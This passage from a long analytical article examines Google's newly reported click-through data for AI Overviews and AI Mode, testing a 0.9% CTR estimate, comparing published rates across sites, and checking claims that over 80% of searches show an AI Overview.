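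This error is close in size to the reported effect. At 7,500 impressions a day, the site has 210,000 in 28 days, of which 21,000 are AI impressions. Suppose a fifth of those came with a regular result. Subtraction then leaves 189,000 regular impressions when there were really 193,200, so the regular CTR calculated from 651 clicks is about 2.2% too high. On a page that got 40% of its impressions from AI answers, the same overlap would create an apparent lift of 13%. The false halo would thus be strongest on the pages with the most AI visibility, which is where Shepard found the strongest effect. He may have measured the effect in some other way, but he told Schwartz that he subtracted AI impressions to get the 0.9%.

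Page-level clicks could settle much of this. Before the opt-out, a page's regular clicks are its total clicks minus the AI clicks that Google now records, and during the opt-out all its clicks are regular. If there was a halo effect, regular clicks would have fallen on pages that Google had been citing and recovered when the site returned to AI answers, while clicks on similar pages that Google had never cited stayed level. The fall would have to be too large to be explained by chance, and Shepard would need to choose the pages by their AI impressions from before the test, without looking at which ones lost clicks. If Google's click data goes back far enough, he could check this for his own site.

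Halo effects are still plausible. A searcher who reads an AI Overview sees the names of the sites it cites before reaching the regular results, and may well prefer a name they have just seen. Advertisers have long relied on this familiarity. PPC Land also asserts that appearing twice on a results page reinforces a site's authority with users, but it offers no test of this.

The marketing agency Seer Interactive (2025) analysed more than 3,100 queries from June 2024 to September 2025 and found that sites cited in AI Overviews had a 35% higher CTR on their regular results than sites that were not. This could be consistent with Shepard's 2.3%, because a halo can act only when the site has both a citation link and a regular result. If half of his AI impressions came with a regular result, such searches would make up about 5% of his regular impressions. A 35% lift on those would raise clicks across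 the site by about 1.8%. The effect could therefore be too small to find in the site's totals but still matter a good deal on the searches where it occurs.

Seer's comparison is a correlation, however. Google may tend to cite sites that people already know and trust, which would get more clicks even without a citation. Seer Interactive also found that cited sites had a 91% higher CTR on their ads. A very strong halo effect could explain that, but so could the fame of the brands. Seer also reported a 68% drop in the CTR of ads on searches with AI Overviews, whereas Agarwal and Sen report experimental evidence in the economics publication ProMarket that showing an AI Overview did not change the number of clicks on sponsored links. The two studies measured slightly different things, but the gap between their results is a reason to be wary of treating Seer's correlations as effects.

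Even a real fall in regular clicks might have a cause other than brand reinforcement, though the site's owner would lose the same clicks either way. Search Engine Land, a trade news site, points out that opting out changes only which brands can appear in AI Overviews. If a rival's link fills the vacant place, it may draw away people who would have clicked the first site's regular result.

### What else changed during the test

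A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the opt-out from changes that would have happened anyway. For this site, even small unrelated changes would shift the estimate. If regular clicks were 5% lower during the test for some unrelated reason, the true AI CTR would be 0.74%. If they were 5% higher, it would be 1.05%. Those two figures span most of the range that Shepard gives.

Shepard opted back in after the test, which gives the estimate some protection against unrelated changes in traffic. According to Schwartz, the 0.9% is relative to the periods both before and after the opt-out. If Shepard gave the two periods equal weight, steady growth would not bias the estimate. For example, a site with 600 regular clicks in the four weeks before the test, 651 during it and 702 afterwards averages 651 outside the test, the same as during it. But a disturbance that coincided with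 the test and then faded would still bias the estimate.

The new posts and brand searches that Schwartz reports could be either kind. Both would usually bring extra regular clicks. If they brought 40 more clicks during the test than in the baseline, the fall due to the opt-out would be 229 clicks instead of 189, and the AI CTR would be about 1.1%. Posts that went up early in the test and kept drawing readers afterwards would distort a two-sided comparison less. People who search for a brand by name are unusually likely to click its site, so a brief rise in brand searches can add clicks without adding many impressions. Extra clicks during the test make the estimate too low, so neither change could have produced a 0.9% estimate if the true rate were zero.

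Seasonal changes in traffic could make the estimate too high or too low. If the site's readers look things up for work, August is probably quiet and September busier. Comparing an August baseline with a September test would then understate the AI clicks. Nobody else can check for this without the dates.

Google was also adjusting its rankings. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control*, dates the general release of the opt-out control to 31 August. Any 28-day test that began on or after that day and ended before his report of 30 October must have overlapped with Google's September spam update, which changed the systems that demote sites for breaking its spam rules. Google announced the update on 24 September. It ended on 8 October, after nearly 14 days, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating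 sites risk demotion*. Schwartz (2026), in *Google September 2026 Spam Update Phase Two Hit September 30th*, thought it had probably affected sites in two waves, on 25–27 and 30 September.

A site that follows the rules may still move up when Google demotes the sites above it, which is another possible reason the tested site's average position improved. If Shepard got the control in August, as some American owners did, he may have avoided the September update. But Search Engine Land reported on 27 August that the August spam update had hit rankings harder than normal, so an August test might have been no better.

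The next big change, Google's November core update, came too late to affect the estimate. Shepard published his account on 5 November. *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the update, a broad revision of Google's ranking systems, took 14 days and finished on 24 November. If Shepard now compares the 0.9% with clicks recorded in December, a mismatch won't necessarily mean that the estimate was wrong, because the update may have changed the click-through rate in between.

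### Applying the figure to other sites

The range of 0.5% to 1.3% describes the uncertainty about one site over a few weeks. It doesn't measure how much other sites differ from that one, and a test with a million clicks on the same site wouldn't either. Google's own figures suggest that sites differ considerably. Schwartz quotes Google as saying that half of the sites with daily AI impressions have a higher CTR in AI answers than in Search overall. Shepard's site is in that half, with an AI CTR about twice its overall rate, but most of the sites that Wilson-Beales checked were not.

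The audience may have helped raise the click-through rate. Shepard writes about search marketing, and if the site he tested has the same readers, many of them study AI answers for a living. They may be more likely than most people to open the links, if only to see what Google cited.

A site's mix of AI Overviews and AI Mode could matter as much. Suppose every site had a CTR of 1.2% in AI Overviews and 0.3% in AI Mode. A site with two-thirds of its AI impressions in AI Overviews would have a combined CTR of 0.9%, while one with two-thirds in AI Mode would have 0.6%. Shepard doesn't give the mix for his site, so other site owners can't adjust for it.

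The 0.9% can serve site owners as a rough guide only if they apply it to AI impressions as Search Console counts them. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Mueller Explains How AI Search Impressions Get Counted* notes that these may be fewer than the AI answers in which a site appears. If a tracking tool finds a site in 10,000 AI answers but Search Console records 6,000 AI impressions, a CTR of 0.9% means 54 clicks. Applying the rate to the tool's count would give an overestimate of 90.

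## Reading the clicks Google now reports

Site owners can now look up how many clicks Google has recorded on their citation links. The first published rates vary widely. Among ten sites that Schwartz checked, the highest click-through rate was about 53 times the lowest. Shepard's estimate of 0.9% would be near the middle of those ten.

### Where to find the clicks

Site owners can find the report in Search Console under Performance, then Generative AI. When the marketing agency BlakSheep Creative checked its clients' sites on 6 December, the report already held about three months of click history (Sanchez, 2026, *Search Console AI Clicks*), which goes back to early September. Shepard had returned his site to AI answers by the end of October, so he should have at least five weeks of recorded clicks to compare with his estimate.

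Some site owners won't find the report because Google shows it only where there is enough data, according to a John Mueller reply quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More*. Any check of recorded clicks therefore leaves out sites that AI answers seldom cite.

The report gives clicks, impressions and average CTR. According to the updated help page that Schwartz quotes, the average CTR is calculated from the totals for the whole period, so days with more impressions count for more. Suppose a site gets 5 clicks from 1,000 AI impressions on Monday and 3 clicks from 100 on Sunday. Its CTR for the two days together is 8 ÷ 1,100, or 0.73%. An owner who exports the daily figures and averages the CTR column will wrongly get 1.75%, the average of 0.5% and 3%.

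A table under the chart breaks the figures down by page, country, device or date. The dates are in Pacific Time, so in winter a day in the report begins at 8 a.m. in London. If a British newspaper publishes an article at 7 a.m., Google counts the article's first hour of clicks under the previous day.

Google's help page, as it stood in June, describes three other details that can distort a CTR:

- The table has a limit of 1,000 rows. A newspaper with 5,000 cited articles can't get its site total by adding up the rows.
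- Filtering by web address makes the chart count impressions by page instead of by site, so the CTR of a filtered section may look low beside the CTR of the whole site.
- Exported files have zeros wherever the report has a dash or a tilde for missing data. An owner who exports dates from before the click history begins should check whether the zeros are real.

Google draws the AI figures from the "Web" search type. To compare them with overall performance, a site owner should set the older Search report to that type and use the same dates and page filter in both reports.

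Google reports on AI features in Discover separately. In that report, it counts an impression only when the user has scrolled the link into view, and only once per result in a session, according to its *Generative AI performance report (Discover)*. Wilson-Beales warns against adding these figures to the main Discover totals or subtracting them, because Google's help pages don't make clear whether the totals already include them.

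### What the report leaves out

Site owners can see which pages people clicked, but not the queries they typed. Google told them it couldn't release individual queries for privacy reasons, because so many are unique. It offers query groups instead, which sort the searches into topics.

Google had already introduced query groups in Search Console Insights, a simpler summary of a site's search traffic. Google forms the groups with AI and warns that they may change over time, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Query Groups Report Comes To Google Search Console Insights* explains. In an example from Google's own site for web developers, clicks fell 9% for search optimisation topics and rose 228% for core web vitals, Google's measures of how well pages load and respond. A site owner who sees a jump like that should check whether Google has regrouped the queries. Small sites may not get groups, because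 Google offers them only to sites with a significant amount of query data, according to its *Insights report* help page.

The other new figure is impression share, which normally means the fraction of possible impressions that a site received. According to Sanchez, Google reports it in bands 20 percentage points wide. If the bands run from 0 to 20%, 20 to 40% and so on, a site's share of the AI answers on a topic could rise from 21% to 39% without changing bands. The figure is too coarse to judge small changes to a page. On launch day, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) described query groups and impression share as still to come, so some site owners may not have them yet.

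Google's report combines AI Overviews and AI Mode. If a site's AI click-through rate falls, its owner can't tell whether people have become less likely to click or whether more of the impressions now come from AI Mode, where each follow-up question can add another impression.

AI clicks and impressions are also missing from the Search Console API, which other software uses to collect a site's data. Wilson-Beales points out that tools relying on it can't analyse the new figures, so publishers have to export them by hand. This is tedious for a company with many sites, although Schwartz says Google's new dashboard covering several properties includes the data.

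Google also announced that nearly a third of clicks from its AI features go to a site that the person hasn't visited from Search in the past year. Owners can't check this for their own sites. Sanchez quotes no equivalent figure for regular results, so the statistic doesn't establish that AI answers are better at introducing people to new sites. It also covers only visits from Search, so someone who reads a site every day through its newsletter could count as a new visitor.

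### The first recorded rates

Schwartz added up the figures for ten sites and found 165 million AI impressions and about 250,000 clicks, a pooled CTR of 0.15%. One site supplied 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks, which allows a separate calculation for the other nine:

| | AI impressions | Clicks | CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site | 153 million | 171,000 | 0.11% |
| Other nine sites | 12 million | 79,000 | 0.66% |
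| All ten sites | 165 million | 250,000 | 0.15% |

Leaving out one site more than quadruples the pooled rate.

The ten sites' rates ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. Five were below 1%, and the top three were 3.58%, 4.23% and 4.74%. These figures put the simple average between about 1.5% and 2.3%, or ten to fifteen times the pooled rate. The median is probably near 1%, since half the sites are below that.

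The pooled rate weights every impression equally, so one huge site can determine it. The simple average weights every site equally, so a few small sites with very high rates can pull it up. The median also counts each site once, but it isn't affected by how far the highest and lowest sites are from the middle.

The median is therefore a better benchmark than the pooled rate for judging how well a site is doing, and the CTR of similar sites is better still. A site with a CTR of 0.5% has more than three times the pooled rate but would probably be in the lower half of Schwartz's ten. The pooled rate is suitable for estimating how many clicks AI answers send to the web as a whole, but that estimate would need a far more representative sample than these ten sites.

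Search Engine Journal's *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (2026) also reports a check of ten sites, whose combined AI CTR was less than half their combined web search CTR. Because these rates are combined, one large site could account for most of the difference, as in Schwartz's figures.

Wilson-Beales found that AI features usually had a lower CTR than a publisher's site overall. On the typical site, they supplied a noticeable minority of clicks from web search. In Discover, they made up a large part of most publishers' visibility but a much smaller part of their clicks. He suggests that readers may have learned enough from the AI feature to move on, or that Google may be using these features for stories that wouldn't have attracted many clicks anyway.

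On two of the sites, recent articles had a higher AI CTR than older ones. Both sites had the same pattern in their overall Search figures, so the difference may have little to do with AI. Among each site's top pages, older articles still brought in a useful share of the AI clicks.

BlakSheep Creative's results for its clients are much more favourable to AI answers:

| Client | AI CTR | Overall Search CTR |
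|---|---|---|
| Vehicle title and registration service | 2.8% | 1.45% |
| Bin cleaning company | 2.4% | 1.52% |
| Bail bonds company | 1.8% | 1.05% |
| Commercial cleaning company | 1.6% | 0.41% |
| Portable storage company | 1.2% | 0.25% |

These figures cover five clients of an agency that sells search marketing to similar businesses. The agency reported the figures itself. Sanchez chose the five clients because they had enough AI traffic to compare. The data runs from 5 September to 4 December.

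The businesses may still differ from publishers because an AI answer can't replace the service they sell. Someone who needs bail has to contact a company, whereas someone who wants an election result may need only the summary. Schwartz likewise thinks the CTR depends on the query and on whether the answer leaves a reason to click. Data from five local businesses can't establish this, but such a difference would explain why two people who check their own clients' sites get opposite impressions.

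Other early analyses range from one site (Haynes, *Google's Generative AI Click Reports In GSC*, 2026) to 143 (Mankle, *Google AI CTR Benchmarks*, 2026). A site owner looking for a benchmark would more naturally start with Mankle's study than with a pooled rate for ten unrelated sites, because it compares industries and types of page.

### How the mix of pages changes the average

Even a single site's average CTR can be misleading. *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages* (Southern, 2026) found that AI links had a lower CTR than regular results across whole sites. But when the same pages were compared, AI links had a higher CTR for every type of page except homepages.

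Both can be true because AI answers and regular results may send people to different pages. Here is an invented site with a homepage and a collection of guides:

| | Regular impressions | Regular CTR | AI impressions | AI CTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homepage | 10,000 | 20% | 500 | 10% |
| Guides | 90,000 | 0.5% | 20,000 | 0.8% |
| Whole site | 100,000 | 2.45% | 20,500 | 1.02% |

Many people who see the homepage in regular results click because they searched for the company by name and want its website. AI answers mostly cite the guides, which get few clicks per impression wherever they appear. The site's AI CTR is therefore less than half its regular CTR, even though people are more likely to click a guide in an AI answer than in the regular results. An owner who looked only at the bottom row might rewrite the guides unnecessarily.

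Wilson-Beales recommends comparing each section of a site, such as news or reviews, with that section's overall CTR instead of the site average.

### Separating AI links from the overall rate

The overall Search report already includes the AI clicks, so comparing a site's AI CTR with its overall CTR partly compares the AI CTR with itself. If no search produced both a citation link and a regular result, the overall CTR would be a weighted average:

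Overall CTR = s × AI CTR + (1 − s) × non-AI CTR

Here *s* is the share of the site's impressions that come from AI answers. An owner can rearrange the formula to find the CTR outside them:

Non-AI CTR = (overall CTR − s × AI CTR) ÷ (1 − s)

Sanchez gives enough detail to try this on the vehicle title service. The service got 1,710 clicks from 60,500 AI impressions, and those clicks were about half of its total from Google. The total was therefore about 3,420 clicks, which implies about 236,000 impressions at an overall CTR of 1.45%. AI answers accounted for about 26% of those impressions.

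Non-AI CTR = (1.45% − 0.26 × 2.8%) ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.0%

The AI CTR was thus nearly three times the rate elsewhere in Search, whereas the published comparison makes it look about twice as high.

The true gap may be even wider because the two reports overlap. The title service's regular results had between 175,000 impressions, if they never appeared alongside a citation link, and 236,000, if every citation link came with a regular result. The other 1,710 clicks therefore give a regular CTR between 0.7% and 1.0%.

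Any owner can calculate the same limits from the two reports by subtracting AI clicks from total clicks, then dividing the result first by total impressions and then by total impressions minus AI impressions. The CTR of the regular results lies between the two answers. If the AI CTR is outside this range, the overlap doesn't affect whether AI or regular results have the higher CTR.

### Google's statement about half of sites

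When it announced the new data, Google said that half of the sites appearing in its AI features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search as a whole. It also claimed billions of clicks a week, a figure that measures total volume rather than click-through rate.

It might seem that including AI clicks in the overall figure makes this comparison meaningless. In the simple case without overlap, it doesn't. The formula can be rewritten as:

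AI CTR − overall CTR = (1 − s) × (AI CTR − non-AI CTR)

Including the AI clicks makes the gap smaller but never changes which rate is higher, because 1 − *s* is positive for any site with impressions outside AI answers.

Overlap between regular results and citation links can change the result for some sites. In the earlier example, a site appears for 1,000 searches, with a regular result in 900, a citation link in 400 and both in 300. The regular results get 9 clicks, a CTR of 1.0%. If the citation links get 5 clicks, their CTR is 1.25%. Google's overall CTR is 1.4%, or 14 clicks from 1,000 impressions. Because 1.25% is below 1.4%, this site would be in the half that does worse in AI answers, even though its citation links have a higher CTR than its regular results.

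Google's 50% may understate how often citation links have a higher CTR than regular results. Comparing the AI CTR with the overall CTR can't overstate it, because whenever the AI CTR is above the overall CTR, it is also above the CTR of regular results. However, Google's stricter rules for counting AI impressions raise the AI CTR relative to that of regular results.

Google's statement can be true even if AI answers send very few clicks per impression overall. Suppose it covered ten sites:

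| Sites | AI impressions per site | AI CTR | Overall CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small sites | 10,000 | 2% | 1% |
| Four medium sites | 100,000 | 0.5% | 1% |
| One large site | 20 million | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Half of the ten sites have a higher CTR in AI answers. Together, the sites have 20.45 million AI impressions and 23,000 clicks, a pooled CTR of 0.11%. Google counts each site equally, so the large site's size doesn't affect the 50%, but that site almost entirely determines the pooled rate.

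The independent evidence is compatible with Google's figure but too weak to confirm it. Schwartz polled people who work in search, and those with a higher CTR in the AI report were usually the slightly smaller group. On Schwartz's own site, the AI CTR was the higher of the two. Most of the sites Wilson-Beales checked had a lower AI CTR, but he cautions that they aren't a fair sample of the web. All five of Sanchez's clients had a higher AI CTR, but an agency picked them.

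For small sites, chance will often decide which rate is higher. A site with 30 AI impressions a day gets about 2,700 in three months. If its true AI CTR is 1%, it should get about 27 clicks, but it could easily get 17 or 37, a recorded CTR of 0.6% or 1.4%. If its overall CTR is also 1%, its AI CTR could look lower or higher by chance alone. Google doesn't appear to have set a minimum beyond daily impressions, so sites like this may make up a good part of both halves.

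### Common misreadings

The simplest mistake is to add the AI clicks to the total in the overall report, which already includes them. For the vehicle title service, this would turn about 3,420 clicks into 5,130. The AI clicks' share of the total is often more informative than their CTR. A site could have an AI CTR of 4% and still get few visits from AI answers because those answers rarely cite it.

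Another mistake is to treat rising AI impressions as success. Wilson-Beales compared two periods and found that AI impressions in Search had risen on every site he checked, while the CTR had fallen on most. If impressions double from 10,000 to 20,000 and the CTR falls from 1% to 0.5%, the site still gets 100 clicks. The extra impressions may come only from Google showing AI answers more often or people asking more follow-up questions in AI Mode.

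CTR can fall even as a site gets more visits from AI answers. If impressions double and clicks rise from 100 to 150, for example, CTR falls from 1% to 0.75%. It makes sense for a site owner to look at clicks first, then at the site's total clicks from Search, since some of the new visitors may previously have come through a regular result.

News publishers have a further problem because, according to Wilson-Beales, Google's help pages don't make clear whether the AI report counts Top Stories links inside AI Overviews. He cites NewzDash data, reported by Press Gazette in July, on UK results for trending news topics. Among the results that had a Top Stories box, a sizeable minority had it inside the AI Overview.

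The effect on a publisher's CTR could be large. Suppose an article has 10,000 AI impressions and 300 clicks, a CTR of 3%. If 2,000 of the impressions and 250 of the clicks came from Top Stories, the links that cite the article as a source would have 50 clicks from 8,000 impressions, or about 0.6%. Most of the clicks the publisher attributed to the AI summary would have come from readers clicking an ordinary headline.

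Wilson-Beales suggests picking ten stories with a high AI CTR, searching for their main topics while they are still live, and saving a screenshot of where the link appears. The screenshots can't separate clicks on the AI summary from clicks elsewhere on the page, and another reader may see a different page a minute later. But if the links keep appearing under Top Stories, the publisher has good reason to doubt that those clicks come from the AI summary.

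## Checking the claim that over 80% of searches show an AI Overview

The claim that over 80% of Google searches show an AI Overview most likely comes from an 83% figure that Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, published on 2 October 2026. That figure covers only branded keywords, which are search terms that include a brand's name. Counts of all searches still put the share below 50% in July. The share of searches or tracked keywords with an AI Overview has risen since then, so the July counts are probably too low now, but nobody appears to have published a figure above 80% for all searches.

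### Where the 83% comes from

Ahrefs headlined its post "AI Overviews Currently Appear for 83% of Branded Searches". Without the word "branded", the number becomes a claim about all searches. The exact figure was 82.91%, for US desktop results on a single day, 29 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* (2026). The headline also omits the country and device, so 日高 (2026), in *ブランド検索の83%にAIによる概要、Ahrefs調査は米国・デスクトップ*, warns Japanese companies not to apply the number to their own market.

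Ahrefs collected 232.8 million results pages between July and September, 92.5 million of them for branded keywords. Its monthly averages are lower than the headline:

| Month in 2026 | Branded keywords with an AI Overview | Non-branded keywords with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| July | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| August | 65.1% | 74.7% |
| September | 73.3% | 78.3% |

The combined September average for branded and non-branded keywords must lie between 73.3% and 78.3%, whatever the mix of the two. Both rates were rising, so the combined rate may have passed 80% in the last days of the month.

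Even then, the figure would not have been a share of searches. Ahrefs' software requested each of these pages itself, which is known as crawling, so no page in the sample represents a person looking something up. Ahrefs doesn't say how many different keywords it crawled, and its description of the sample doesn't mention weighting them by how often people search for them. A phrase that ten people type in a month could count as much as one that a million people type. Ahrefs also doesn't explain how it decides that a keyword is branded.

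The other published figures above 80% also describe particular kinds of search. Deda (2026), in *AI Overviews Appear on 82.5% of US Brand Searches [Study]*, again covers brands, using data from the software company SE Ranking. The 88% in Semrush's *AI Overviews have nearly doubled across five commercial search modifiers* is for commercial keywords, up from 46%. A modifier is a word such as "reviews" or "pricing" that suggests the searcher is thinking of buying something. The figure for review keywords rose the most, from 30.14% to 89.04% in 12 months, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews now hit 88% of tracked commercial keywords, Semrush finds*.

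Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost 100% Of People Also Ask Results Are Answered By Google AI* reports an even higher figure, but for a different part of the page: AI wrote 97% of the answers under "People also ask", Google's box of related questions, in the first week of September, up from 86% in August. Google labels these answers as AI Overviews, so they are easy to confuse with the AI Overviews that respond to the search itself, but they respond to the questions in the box.

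### The rise in September

Google began showing AI Overviews for many more brand searches in September. Ahrefs ran a separate weekly check, searching for 100 global brands by name alone. On 1 July, 5 of 98 usable results had an AI Overview. The count was 13 on 26 August, 42 on 9 September and 63 on 30 September.

So in July, AI Overviews were rare for brand names alone, such as "Nike", but common for branded keywords in general. Most of the branded keywords that had one must have been longer searches, perhaps ones like "are Nike shoes good for flat feet".

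The search-analytics company DemandSphere found an even sharper rise later in the month. Its *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026) reports that coverage of the company's branded keywords stayed near 27% for most of September and reached 90.5% on the 27th. Search Engine Journal reported that coverage was down to 82.06% two days later, so a headline figure could differ by about eight points depending on which of the two days a writer chose.

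On 29 September, DemandSphere's and Ahrefs' figures were within a percentage point of each other. This is weak confirmation, because even very different samples tend to agree once almost all the searches in them show an AI Overview. DemandSphere counts all its markets and devices, while Ahrefs counted US desktop results. DemandSphere had started the month at about 26%, while Ahrefs' average for August was 65%.

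Two counts made on the same day can also differ widely. On 30 September, when Ahrefs found AI Overviews for 63 of its 100 brand names, Chris Long of the search agency Nectiv found them for 93 of 100 "enterprise brands". Chance would hardly ever produce a 30-point gap between two samples of that size from the same population, so either Long's brands must have differed from Ahrefs' in a way that affects how often AI Overviews appear, or the two collected their results differently. Long didn't publish the full list, so nobody else can tell which.

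Google doesn't appear to have explained the rise. It had not commented when Search Engine Journal covered the figures in early October, and no one has confirmed that Google made a change in late September. In August, Google confirmed that it expands some AI Overviews automatically, but that affects how much of an AI Overview people see, not how many searches show one. Several trackers found a rise in brand coverage, so a fault in one company's software is unlikely to explain it. It is less clear whether Google made one change or several, because coverage jumped for Ahrefs' brand names about two weeks before it did for DemandSphere's keywords.

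The rise also affects how site owners should interpret their recorded clicks, which go back to early September. Suppose Google started showing AI Overviews for searches on a company's name halfway through that period, and cited the company in them. Because brand searchers are so likely to click, the company's AI CTR could go up in October without any improvement in its pages.

### Counts that cover all kinds of search

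The most useful published figures for searches in general are from July. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reports that AI Overviews appear for 43% of all queries according to Similarweb and 48% according to Semrush, up from about 13% to 20% a year earlier. Similarweb's figure comes from its 2026 report on generative AI, according to Shopifreaks' *Google’s AI Overviews now appear in 43% of searches* (2026).

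A month later, Advanced Web Ranking, which tracks 8,000 keywords in the United States, had much higher figures. On 31 August, AI Overviews appeared in 75.24% of its personalised results and 64.99% of its non-personalised ones, according to *AI Overviews Just Hit 75%* (2026) by the marketing agency Xponent21. The agency describes the non-personalised figure as what someone with no search history would see.

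| Counted by | Date | What it counted | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarweb | Reported July | All queries | 43% |
| Semrush | Reported July | All queries | 48% |
| Advanced Web Ranking | 31 August | 8,000 US keywords, personalised | 75% |
| Advanced Web Ranking | 31 August | 8,000 US keywords, non-personalised | 65% |
| Ahrefs | September average | US desktop, non-branded keywords | 78% |
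| DemandSphere | 27 September | Branded keywords, all markets and devices | 90.5% |
| Ahrefs | 29 September | US desktop, branded keywords | 83% |
| Ahrefs | 30 September | 100 bare brand names in the US | 63% |
| Deda | Published October | US brand searches | 82.5% |
| Semrush | Reported October | Commercial keywords with five modifiers | 88% |

No tracker appears to have published a comparable figure for November or December. The latest figure from Similarweb's data is for AI Mode, which accounted for 6.8% of searches in October (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*). Counting all searches that produce any kind of AI answer means adding these to the searches that show an AI Overview. If half of ordinary searches showed an AI Overview and 6.8% of all searches took place in AI Mode, about 53% of all searches would produce an AI answer.

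### Why the counts disagree

The September rise can't explain the whole gap, because Advanced Web Ranking's figure was already 65% to 75% in August. The biggest difference is probably in what each company counts. A search-weighted figure counts a keyword every time someone searches for it, rather than just once as a keyword-weighted figure does.

Here is an invented set of ten keywords:

| Keywords | Number of keywords | Monthly searches for each | Total searches | AI Overview shown? |
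|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of popular websites | 2 | 2,000 | 4,000 | No |
| Longer questions | 8 | 500 | 4,000 | Yes |
| All | 10 | | 8,000 | |

Eight of the ten keywords show an AI Overview, so keyword-weighted coverage is 80%. But those eight account for only 4,000 of the 8,000 searches, so search-weighted coverage is 50%. A headline writer could honestly use either number, as long as they described the 80% as a share of keywords.

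Deda found that the most searched brands are less likely to trigger AI Overviews. A count that gives every keyword equal weight should therefore overestimate how often people see an AI Overview when they search for brands.

The share of keywords with an AI Overview can also understate the share of searches that show one. In May 2025, Ahrefs' *Insights From 55.8M AI Overviews Across 590M Searches* reported AI Overviews for 9.46% of keywords but at least 12.8% of searches. These figures imply that people searched for keywords with an AI Overview at least about 40% more often, on average, than for those without. In the invented example, they searched for them only a quarter as often. No standard adjustment can therefore convert a share of keywords into a share of searches.

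Xponent21 confuses keywords with searches when it writes that three out of four searches by a known Google user now return an AI answer. Advanced Web Ranking found AI Overviews for about 6,000 of its 8,000 keywords. Those 6,000 keywords could account for well under three-quarters of searches, or for more.

The kinds of keyword in the sample also matter. *Google AI Overviews Decoded*, from Northwestern University's Spiegel Research Center, describes a test of 160 queries. AI Overviews appeared for 98% of informational queries, 40% of commercial ones, 35% of navigational ones (where someone wants a particular site) and none of the transactional ones. The overall figure was 43%, which is the average of the four rates with equal weight. If 70% of the queries had been informational and 10% of each other type, the same rates would have given an overall figure of 76%. The 43% matches Similarweb's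 figure, but only because of the mix of queries tested.

Subject matter makes a similar difference. In September 2025, Ahrefs found AI Overviews for 3.2% of shopping keywords, 7.9% of local searches and 15.1% of news keywords. A tracker whose customers were mostly shops would have reported far less coverage than one whose customers published health advice. MediaCat's *Branded searches are down* cites a study of 55,393 trending queries in which AI Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all queries but 64.7% of those phrased as questions. These percentages may well be out of date, but there is little reason to think the differences between types of search have disappeared.

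Personalisation can also change whether AI Overviews appear to be spreading or declining. Between August and November 2025, Advanced Web Ranking's figure for the share of searches showing an AI Overview rose from 56.4% to 60.32% with personalisation, but fell from 54.32% to 43.45% without it.

Most US searches probably now show an AI Overview, but it is rather unlikely that four in five did by the end of September. For a rough estimate, suppose a fifth of searches are for bare brand names, and that coverage of those rose from 5% to 63%, as in Ahrefs' panel. That alone would add nearly 12 points to the July figures of 43% and 48%, giving 55% to 60%. The one-fifth share is an assumption, and coverage of the most popular brands may have changed less than it did in the panel. Coverage of non-branded keywords rose by only 4.8 points between July and September in Ahrefs' data. On these figures,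 overall coverage could have gone from 48% to 80% only if about half of all searches were for bare brand names, which seems too many.

For site owners, the share of their own site's searches that show an AI Overview is more useful than any of these averages. They can estimate it by taking the site's main queries from the overall Search report, looking each one up on Google, and weighting the results by impressions. Suppose 16 of a site's top 20 queries show an AI Overview, but the other four bring 60% of the impressions. Coverage is then 80% by query but 40% by impression, and the second number is closer to what the site's potential visitors see. Google's results change from day to day, so the check is worth repeating.

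### Why coverage can't be multiplied by 0.9%

Multiplying the share of searches that show an AI Overview (80%) by the click-through rate (0.9%) does not give the share of searches that lead to a website, even if both numbers are right. The 0.9% is Shepard's estimate for one site's citation links, but an AI Overview usually cites several sites, and people can still click the regular results.

In a hypothetical set of 2,000 searches, half show an AI Overview. Each AI Overview cites the same five sites, every searcher sees all five links, and nobody clicks more than once.

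| Cited site | AI impressions | CTR | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1.2% | 12 |
| B | 1,000 | 0.9% | 9 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |
| D | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| E | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| All five | 5,000 | 0.6% | 30 |

Of the 1,000 searches with an AI Overview, 30 (3%) end with a click on a citation link and 270 end with a click on a regular result. Of the 1,000 searches without an AI Overview, 500 end with a click. In all, 800 of the 2,000 searches, or 40%, lead to a website.

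Multiplying 50% coverage by site B's click-through rate of 0.9% gives 0.45%, or 9 searches. This counts only the clicks to site B, and the other 791 are missing.

The correct calculation uses the share of searches that end in a click anywhere on the page:

Searches that reach a website = coverage × click share with an AI Overview + (1 − coverage) × click share without one

Suppose half of searches show an AI Overview, and 30% of those searches lead to a click, compared with 50% of the rest. The share of all searches that lead to a click is then 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 50%, or 40%. If 80% of searches showed an AI Overview and the two click shares stayed the same, the overall share would be 34%, nearly fifty times the 0.72% found by multiplying 80% by the study's 0.9% click-through rate. Neither click share can be calculated from the 0.9%.

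Multiplying the 0.9% by the number of cited sites doesn't fix the shortcut. In the example, five times 0.9% is 4.5%, but the true figure for citation links is 3%. Adding up real sites' rates doesn't work either, because Google counts an AI impression only when the link has come into view. Suppose site E's link is in the collapsed part of the AI Overview and only 200 of the 1,000 searchers expand it. Site E now has 200 AI impressions and still one click, so its CTR is 0.5% instead of 0.1%. The five rates then add up to 3.4%, although the number of clicks hasn't changed.

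Every AI Overview in Advanced Web Ranking's August data was partly hidden behind a "Show more" button, according to Xponent21. When Google expands more of them automatically, more links should come into view and gain AI impressions. Sites' CTRs could then fall even if coverage and clicks stayed the same.

The figure of over 80% covers only AI Overviews on ordinary results pages, while the 0.9% click-through rate also covers links in AI Mode.

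## How many clicks AI Overviews take from websites

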